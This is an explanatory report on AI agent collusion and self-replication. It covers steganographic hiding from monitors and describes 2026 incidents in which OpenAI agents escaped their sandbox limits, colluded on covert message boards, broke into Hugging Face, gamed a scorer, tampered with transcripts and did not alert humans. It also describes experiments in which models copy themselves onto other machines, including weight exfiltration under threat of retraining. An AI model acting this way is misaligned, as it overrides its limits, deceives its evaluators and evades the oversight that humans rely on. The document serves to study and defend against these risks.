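Before reading the letter, the warden thinks it is as likely to have hidden content as not. A letter of kind C arrives. Under perfect hiding, 20% of letters with hidden content are of this kind, and so are 20% of ordinary ones, so the warden has no reason to change the odds. The same is true of A and B. If the warden accuses the writer of every C letter, that catches 20% of the letters with hidden content and wrongly flags 20% of the ordinary ones. Any other rule based on the text alone also flags equal shares of both, so the warden is right half the time.

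Cachin measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities by their *relative entropy*. If P(x) is the probability of letter x without hidden content and Q(x) is its probability with hidden content, the relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible letters. Perfect hiding means that P and Q are identical. Every ratio is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and D = 0. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

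For the imperfect method in the table, D is about 0.044 bits. A C letter now points slightly towards hidden content, and the warden's best rule is right 55% of the time. Cachin also proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of hidden messages, which here is about 97% for a single letter.

More letters help the warden only if the hiding is imperfect. Suppose it is, and that Alice hides content in either every letter or none, with each letter independent of the others. The warden can then tell which she is doing about nine times in ten after 100 letters, and almost always after 1,000.

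Perfect hiding requires Alice and Bob to share a secret key, because Cachin assumes that the warden knows everything else about their method. Prisoners could agree on a key before their arrest, but agents meeting for the first time have had no chance to do so. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the agents' shared history of earlier rounds served a similar purpose to a key.

Alice also needs an accurate model of normal letters. Cachin points out that a message disguised as random bits is perfectly hidden among other random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Language models make it more realistic to assume that Alice has such a model, because they write by drawing from probabilities that a computer can calculate. But matching the language model's usual output is not enough if the overseer expects something different. A code reviewer that started sending long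 essays about gardening would attract attention, even if the prose were natural.

The prisoners also need to exchange enough letters, and the letters need to vary enough. If the only normal letter reads "approved", Alice can't change anything in it to hide a message. She can hide more in a longer letter, and she may have to spread a long plan over many letters.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn use a less demanding standard, under which no warden with realistic computing power can tell letters with hidden messages from ordinary ones. They prove that such hiding is possible if there are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, known as one-way functions. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

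*Perfectly Secure Steganography* distinguishes a passive warden, who only reads the letters, from an active one, who alters them to make communication harder. Dineen and colleagues tested an active warden by having another agent paraphrase the messages. Paraphrasing disrupted communication between agents that had already learned to understand each other. But when it began with the first message, all three pairs in the test still learned to communicate.

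Perfect hiding defeats a monitor that relies on the text, but one that also sees the agents' chains of thought, tool use and actions has other evidence. For example, if an AI reviewer approves 300 changes and never runs a test, the monitor can see that in the logs, whatever the reviewer's messages look like.

### Tests of hidden communication since 2024

Motwani and colleagues applied this theory to AI agents. They split an agent's reward into one part for achieving its main goal and another for obeying the rules. Collusion raises the first part, but it lowers the second only if somebody notices. Suppose honest work earns 10 points, collusion earns 14 and an agent that gets caught loses 8. Colluding openly would leave the agent with 6 points, so it has a reason to collude only if it can do so secretly. The secrecy doesn't have to be perfect, because collusion earns more on average than honest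 work as long as the chance of getting caught is below 50%.

Motwani and colleagues then tested the component skills in models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Larger models generally did better, and GPT-4 did markedly better than its predecessors. But GPT-4 agents got hidden information past an overseer only about 26% of the time, and the model could not perform standard encryption without tools. In a simulated insider-trading case, GPT-4 refused to pass on tips until it and the user had some knowledge in common that the overseer appeared to lack. It then passed them on, despite instructions not to. The researchers concluded that the models of the time could not manage advanced steganography, and that monitoring would probably contain the risk.

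That reassurance no longer holds for some models. Shirnin and Kudelya tested seven newer ones on 300 pairs of words. One instance of a model was given the target word in each pair and wrote a description of both words. A separate instance of the same model read the descriptions and had to pick the target. To rule out success from simply favouring one word, the researchers counted a pair only if the model also picked correctly when the target was switched, so guessing would score 25%.

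With no restrictions, five of the seven models scored above 90%, often by stating the answer outright. The researchers then told the sender to avoid signals that an ordinary reader would notice, and counted as a failure any description that an inspecting model flagged. Six models fell to between 5% and 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from 98% to 23%, mainly because it kept reasoning until it reached its output limit.

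The inspector was a small model acting as a casual reader, so a more suspicious inspector might have caught more of these signals. The receivers also knew there was something to find, so the agents did not have to work out how to make first contact. A smaller test used 30 pairs of words that three of the models had all handled successfully with their own copies. When the sender and receiver were different models, success fell to between 40% and 83%.

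## The 2026 OpenAI incidents: isolated agents that organised themselves

In most experiments on collusion, researchers give the agents a communication channel and watch how they use it. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found their own channels. On one channel, they divided up work, argued over rules and planned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took eleven days to notice, even though the agents made little effort to hide their messages.

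OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August 2026. Another account appeared the same day from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they analysed a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI paid METR nothing for the assessment but supplied about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published.

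### Notes on a server and a missed alert

The agents ran in *sandboxes*, closed computing environments meant to control what they could reach. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server called Artifactory, which stored software packages. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same server, and many shared one login.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they did not have to break in to create the first message board. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an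 agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

A month later, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, gained administrator control of the server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff misjudged how serious this was and advised that the test didn't have to stop.

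The agents then generated so much traffic that the server crashed late on 4 July. This time responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. On 6 July they switched to a new server, which erased the messages. They also fixed the weaknesses they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the board existed or why it was important. Testing resumed on 7 July.

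### The board returns, and agents attack Hugging Face

Erasing the messages did not change what the agents had learned. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training happened while the old board was up. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents running on the prototype found a new way to leave notes on the new server.

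The main board began at about 23:00 that evening, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted a message on a server that many other agents were using. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and fetch a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its flaw could never lead to the flag, and it had noticed the other agents on the server, so it asked there for ideas. The server was a natural meeting place because agents looking for a way around their restrictions had few other places to try. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote on finding the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, not realising that it had inspired the others.

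Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They spent the next four days trying to defeat the check they expected. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

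The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server, and in the afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the company's servers. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

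After the first breakthrough, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents on the board in this period, more than 90% joined, most of them soon after arriving. Over the whole incident, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and the roughly 1,200 on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board, but few of those that found it refused to join the attack.

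The attack faded for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's oversight. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

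OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, this time about activity on its own systems. Agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator control that day, using material that earlier agents had left on the package server. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

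### How order arose on the board

About ten hours after the main board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark where OpenAI removed part of the name). PHASEONE10841 sent it a dossier of findings and handed over its research.

PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate to avoid "too many duplicate efforts". It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, mostly to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. The agents that accepted often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But PHASEONE[big] did not control the whole group. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, dividing the attackers into specialised "lanes".

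The agents also developed rules for handling shared property. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, put a "HOLD" on an action or "VETO" another agent's plan. In one case, a file that a team needed for its cheating project disappeared, and the file's owner, B, didn't respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. D looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. None came, so D restored the file, and B later thanked it.

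Other attempts went badly. An agent with a riskier plan allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. Another agent complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. On the evening of 9 July, an agent announced a personal mailbox where others could leave messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the board had become too cluttered to read. The agents it corresponded with gradually began using its mailbox, and others copied the arrangement. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had involved mailboxes.

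Agents adopted digital signatures last. Anybody could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages with a secret key, so readers could check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published keys, and 429 signed messages had appeared by the end of the day. However, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

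Some of the impression that the agents were a small society inventing its institutions may come from how the investigators worked. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search it and summarise what they found. These analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that they may have exaggerated how well the agents on the board coordinated. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators didn't catch it lying but can't rule out that it did. The counts of messages, mailboxes and signatures are more reliable than the stories, because they come mostly from searches for fixed patterns of text.

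### Agents that risked their own tasks

On the board, agents near the end of their runs repeatedly helped others, though they could expect no favours in return. Some spent their last hours passing on what they knew. Others volunteered their own test environments for experiments that could make their tasks impossible to finish but would help the group learn about the scorer or the server.

PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer received permission to proceed only if it would "accept permadeath". Another, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told it to "honor commit", arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A appears to have run the experiment. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator's account of the findings,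 describes agents as pressing each other into such sacrifices "in a very human way".

Some of these experiments ended the volunteer's run. One agent, 53927, agreed to try a procedure that might crash its environment and promised to report the result. Its transcript stops right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew more worried, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

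Many of the sacrifices were smaller than they look. Agents that had already seen their flag believed the imaginary check would fail them whatever they did, and they called themselves "poisoned". "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one reasoned before giving up a large remaining budget. Agents could also put their own scores first. The agent that first proposed a way for others to learn about the scorer after handing in their answers removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

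Self-interest still does not easily explain how much the agents helped each other. They routinely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents using the group's work without contributing. The agents could have helped because they had a common aim, since hundreds of them had impossible tasks and needed the same trick, or because they had a trained habit of helping teammates. Both were present, and nobody has yet run the prototype in a setting that would separate their effects.

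### What the attackers wanted, and why nobody raised the alarm

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. It recorded every reason that appeared in each agent's reasoning, so most agents are counted under more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
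|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 agents joined the attack mainly to get information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to get solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives can overlap, because an agent might want another's records to see how the scorer had graded them. The 21 agents who mentioned helping peers were a minority, but that figure covers only their reasons for joining this attack, and an agent could help the group in other ways.

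The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). That peer had itself found the stolen access to Hugging Face, so it evidently had some limits but applied them inconsistently.

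Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none of them did so. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to report because no user was present in a test run, and they didn't look for another way. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. So an agent may recognise a security breach and still report it only to the group responsible.

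About 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale tampering by the agents. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, their goal was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to escape human notice. Agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but usually to remove whatever was blocking the next step, with little thought for keeping the whole operation secret.

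### A separate group on a German wiki

Another group of agents had been organising on the public internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, documents about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on an old German-language programmers' wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

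These agents were taking a timed test in which they looked up figures on public websites, usually over five rounds of questions. OpenAI had meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on the wiki, and agents that were further along in the test told the rest what questions to expect and which answers they had given. The first edit came on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June. Three days later, an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

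Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and a day later the edits almost stopped. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the board and stepped in. The timing supports this, but the researchers had no access to OpenAI's records or to the agents' chains of thought. They also believe that these agents were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two were unrelated and that the wiki did not belong in a report on Hugging Face. But Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress.

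The wiki's edit history also let researchers test how much organisation a group needs. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examined 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. The typical username was active for about two hours, and agents remembered nothing from earlier runs. Nobody built a page index, so a newcomer had to guess a page's name or choose from a list of the latest edits.

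Newcomers mostly copied what they could see. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, the next agent to choose a page from the list had about a one in five chance of choosing it. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put it in theirs. De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that picked pages at random from the recent edits, with no leader and no information about which pages were useful. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

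Copying explains where the agents gathered and how they wrote, but not why they decided to share answers. Nobody logged what the agents read, so the study's account of what they saw is inferred. The study does show that a crowd can look well organised without anything like PHASEONE[big] in charge. Such a crowd is also easy to steer, because whoever writes on a page first strongly influences everyone who comes later.

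The Hugging Face group seems to have organised itself through both imitation and deliberate coordination. Its agents copied mailboxes and followed others into the attack, but they also planned, delegated and negotiated.

More cases may emerge. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have kept finding more sites where agents gathered.

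### OpenAI's explanation and the investigators'

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": some test tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The evidence for the first cause is strong. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

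OpenAI traces the underlying habits to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. When OpenAI reviewed old chains of thought, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common during the training that led to the prototype.

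Collaboration may have spread in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes this led them to collaborate through unapproved channels too. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but there was a sharp rise in serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared. This is the best evidence so far that teaching agents to cooperate can also teach them to collude. However, it comes from a retrospective review, and OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without the messaging tool to see whether the unauthorised communication disappears.

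Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI that the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. The difference matters because overseers use the scorer to judge agents, so an agent that learns how to fool it could use that knowledge on every later test. The figures from the 100 transcripts support Wijk and colleagues' conclusion, though 89 of those agents also mentioned solutions or records.

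The accounts also differ on tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different sets of logs, but neither account makes this clear.

"Rare" fairly describes the attack on Hugging Face, which needed a particular test, long-running agents and a good deal of luck. The word fits the agents' organising less well, because they set up unapproved message boards in at least three different settings within about two months. The agents that left notes in May were working on spreadsheets and protein data, and those on the wiki were looking up statistics.

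When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell in early tests to less than 1% of its previous level. If that result holds up, customers face much less risk than these events might suggest. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own research environment, without those protections.

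The independent investigators could not determine what caused the behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They focused on one week in July and could not run the prototype themselves. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

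None of the published evidence shows these agents trying to gain lasting power. They did seek power in a narrower sense, taking administrator control of a server and another company's login details to pass a test that would be over within days. Many of them also put their own runs at risk for the group, contrary to what we would expect from instrumental convergence.

Later agents nevertheless inherited some of what they had gained. After 13 July, another wave of agents found the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents regained control of OpenAI's server using what earlier agents, running on a different model, had left behind.

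## Copying: how AI systems could spread to new machines and multiply

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left notes and tools for later agents, but OpenAI still decided how many agents ran. An AI system that could set up working copies of itself on other people's machines would no longer depend on its developer to run more copies. In tests, models have now made such copies from start to finish, but the targets were easy and researchers had told the models to do it.

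### What a copy needs

Suppose one of the insurer's coding agents tried to set up a copy that would outlast the insurer's account. The copy would need the model's weights and a computer with enough memory to run them. The agent would need money to pay for that computer, or stolen access to one that someone else pays for. To persist, the copy would also have to restart after a crash and keep running when the machine's owner tries to remove it.

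In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used much the same list to build RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of its components and were improving rapidly. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would meet it.

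Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. If that score comes from separate tasks, as in RepliBench, it overstates how often a model could replicate from start to finish. For example, if replication had four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time.

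Openly published weights are easy to get. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, agents worked this out themselves and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on. None of these tests required a model to steal its own weights from its developer.

Instead of stealing its own weights, the insurer's agent could install an open model and give that model its instructions and notes. This would be easier, but the copy would be less faithful because it would inherit the aims written in the instructions and not those the original model had learned in training.

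### Complete copies on easy targets

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether agents could carry out all the steps together. In each run, an agent on one server had to break into another and install a working model there, along with the software that let the model act as an agent. The researchers gave each target server a single, easily exploited security flaw. They counted a run as a success if the installed model answered requests.

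Models running on their developers' servers can't access their own weights, so the Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. The Qwen agents copied their own weights.

| Model | Runs in which it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
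| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rate for the Claude Opus family rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The improvement came in the stages after hacking. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in every run, but it usually failed to move the model across or get it working. Opus 4.6 rarely failed at those later stages. The developers have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what current models can do on the same targets.

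A copy that can't make further copies poses a limited danger, so Air and colleagues tested whether an AI agent's copies could also copy themselves. They set up four commercially rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first. The agent copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

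This chain was demonstrated only once, and in repeated tests copying often failed at each step. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, with each later test starting from a successful copy. At those rates, an agent with one try per target would succeed on all three about once in a thousand runs. But agents can try more than once, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better on the first target.

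Real targets would be harder to attack than the test machines, which had none of the usual defences and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which machine to attack, and it always had the powerful graphics processors (GPUs) that the model needed. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such hardware is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory.

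The tests also didn't require agents to earn money, because the agents used stolen access instead of renting machines. By the researchers' figures, a machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so a copy that paid for its own machine would need a steady income. The tests largely left out persistence as well. The researchers counted a run as a success once the copy answered, so the results don't show whether a copy could last for weeks while somebody tried to remove it.

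Installing Qwen3.5-122B meant moving about 119 gigabytes of weights, a transfer that defenders could look for, but companies that work with AI routinely move files that large. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for an organisation to detect an intruder.

### Spreading to cheap devices

A model small enough to run on household electronics would have far more machines to spread to. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested parts of this idea at Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so writing 100,000 tokens would take about three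 days.

In their fullest test, an agent had to spread through a sealed-off network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two simplifications that made this easier than spreading in the real world. The devices had an open connection that required no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

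Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that the network test involved no real break-in, and that the model directing the spread never copied itself onto the devices. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But the test by Air and colleagues included break-ins and complete self-copies, on larger machines. Together, the two studies suggest that self-replication across cheap devices still requires a model small enough to run on them and skilled enough to break in and copy itself.

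Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them. The smallest models can fail at even simpler jobs. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter model control of three household devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices and didn't exist.

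If such a replicator did work, it would probably spread slowly, and Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to take days to double. It would still be difficult to remove because it would have no central server to switch off. The same is true of ordinary malware, but a model could also work out how to run on a device its maker never planned for.

### Being able to copy and being inclined to

Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so their results measure ability rather than inclination. They report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models became much better at it. The refusals in the table also suggest limited inclination, because some models often declined to copy anything even when instructed. However, the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task.

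In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents a reason to copy themselves but did not tell them to. Each agent ran as an online service and had to keep it available, while an automated process kept shutting down its instances to save resources. Starting more instances in the same place would not work for long, because the process would shut those down too. The agent had to set up a separate service that the process would not touch.

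Of the 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one extra instance in some of their runs, but only 7 completed the task in any run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20% of its runs but tried to expand beyond three instances in 80% of its runs. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these success rates are out of date.

The agents could have behaved this way without any wish to survive. They had been told to keep a service from ever going down, and an engineer with the same job might well have started a backup. In an earlier experiment by the laboratory, a threat of shutdown led some models to copy themselves even though this was prohibited, which is clearer evidence of an inclination to do so.

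Air and colleagues describe a stronger example from 2024, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% under control conditions. This suggests that how likely a model is to copy itself can depend heavily on the information it has been given about its future.

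So far, the inclination to self-copy has appeared in response to particular pressures. Air and colleagues warn that training for long, independent tasks could make it more general, as instrumental convergence would predict. The OpenAI agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, which is some evidence against this. An agent able to copy itself could also spread without this inclination if a criminal released it with instructions to do so.

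### When leaks outpace removal

Whether unauthorised copies multiply depends on m, the average number of copies each one leaves running, counting itself if it survives, after a fixed period such as an hour or a week. If ten copies are running at the start, an m of 2 gives an average of 20 after one period and 40 after two, while an m of 0.8 gives 8 and then 6.4.

The average number of new copies each copy makes, m, depends on how many machines it attacks, how often it succeeds and how quickly defenders remove it. At a 9% success rate, a copy that attacks ten machines before defenders remove it makes 0.9 new copies on average, so its lineage tends to shrink. If slower removal lets it attack twenty, it makes 1.8 on average, and the lineage tends to grow.

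A lineage with m below 1 eventually dies out. When m is 0.8, a single copy has on average 0.8^20 ≈ 0.01 descendants after 20 steps, so the chance that any are left is at most about 1%. Keeping m below 1 therefore seems a natural safety target, and *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes it as Anthropic's stated objective.

Cadotte shows why this target is not enough if new copies keep escaping. Suppose a company runs A(0) authorised agents and their number grows by a factor g at each step. At each step, the authorised agents also produce unauthorised copies at a rate of ε per agent. If there are no unauthorised copies at the start, their expected number after t steps is

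U(t) = εA(0)(g^t − m^t)/(g − m).

If 1,000 authorised agents grow by 20% a step (g = 1.2), with ε = 0.001 and m = 0.8, the first step produces one unauthorised copy. At the second step, 0.8 of that copy remains on average and the larger authorised population adds 1.2, making 2. The third step leaves 1.6 of those and adds 1.44, making 3.04. The formula adds up the unauthorised copies produced at every step, after allowing for how much each batch has shrunk since.

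| Step | Authorised agents | Unauthorised copies if m = 0.8 | Unauthorised copies if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2,488 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6,192 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 38,338 | 95.8 | 31.9 |

Every escaped lineage in the m = 0.8 column is dying out, but the total keeps rising because new copies keep escaping. In the last column, defenders remove every unauthorised copy within one step, before it can reproduce, and there are still about 32 at step 20, all newly escaped. Faster removal lowers the total but can't stop it growing as long as the authorised population keeps growing and leaking at the same rates.

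Reducing leaks works better, though growth in the authorised population eventually cancels a one-off reduction. Cutting ε to a tenth would also cut the number of unauthorised copies to a tenth, but with 20% growth per step the number would be back to its old level in about 13 steps. If the company stopped the leaks completely at step 20, the 96 unauthorised copies would fall to about 10 after ten more steps and to about one after twenty. If it let the leaks continue but held its authorised population at 1,000, the number of unauthorised copies would level off at 5.

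The example is less alarming in relative terms, because unauthorised copies settle at about one for every 400 authorised agents and never overtake them. A company might tolerate that ratio if each copy could do only minor damage. The absolute number matters more if a few dozen copies could steal weights or cause serious harm.

The model also holds g, m and ε constant. Copies that need scarce hardware would run out of suitable machines, which would lower m. Engineers would probably fix the causes of early leaks, which would lower ε, while more capable AI systems might raise both m and ε. Nobody has published measurements of m or ε for a deployed AI system, so the example doesn't show whether real leaks would grow this way.

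Averages can also hide rare disasters. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a copy at each step, about one copy escapes per step. The average is the same if the agents share a flaw that lets them all leak together about once every thousand steps. The company would then usually see no leaks and occasionally see a thousand at once. Shared flaws are quite plausible among instances of one model.

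### Lineages that help each other grow

The value of m can also change when different lineages meet. Suppose one kind of agent writes code and another manages servers, and each can launch both kinds. At every step, an agent leaves on average 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.8 of the other:

| | Per coding agent | Per server agent |
|---|---|---|
| New coding agents | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New server agents | 0.8 | 0.5 |

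At each step, each agent leaves an average of 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.8 of the other kind, so the combined population of coding and server agents grows by 30%. If there are 100 of each kind now, there will be 130 of each after one step and about 371 of each after five. An evaluator who counts only the coding agents that come from coding agents, or only the server agents that come from server agents, would miss this growth because each of those counts halves at every step.

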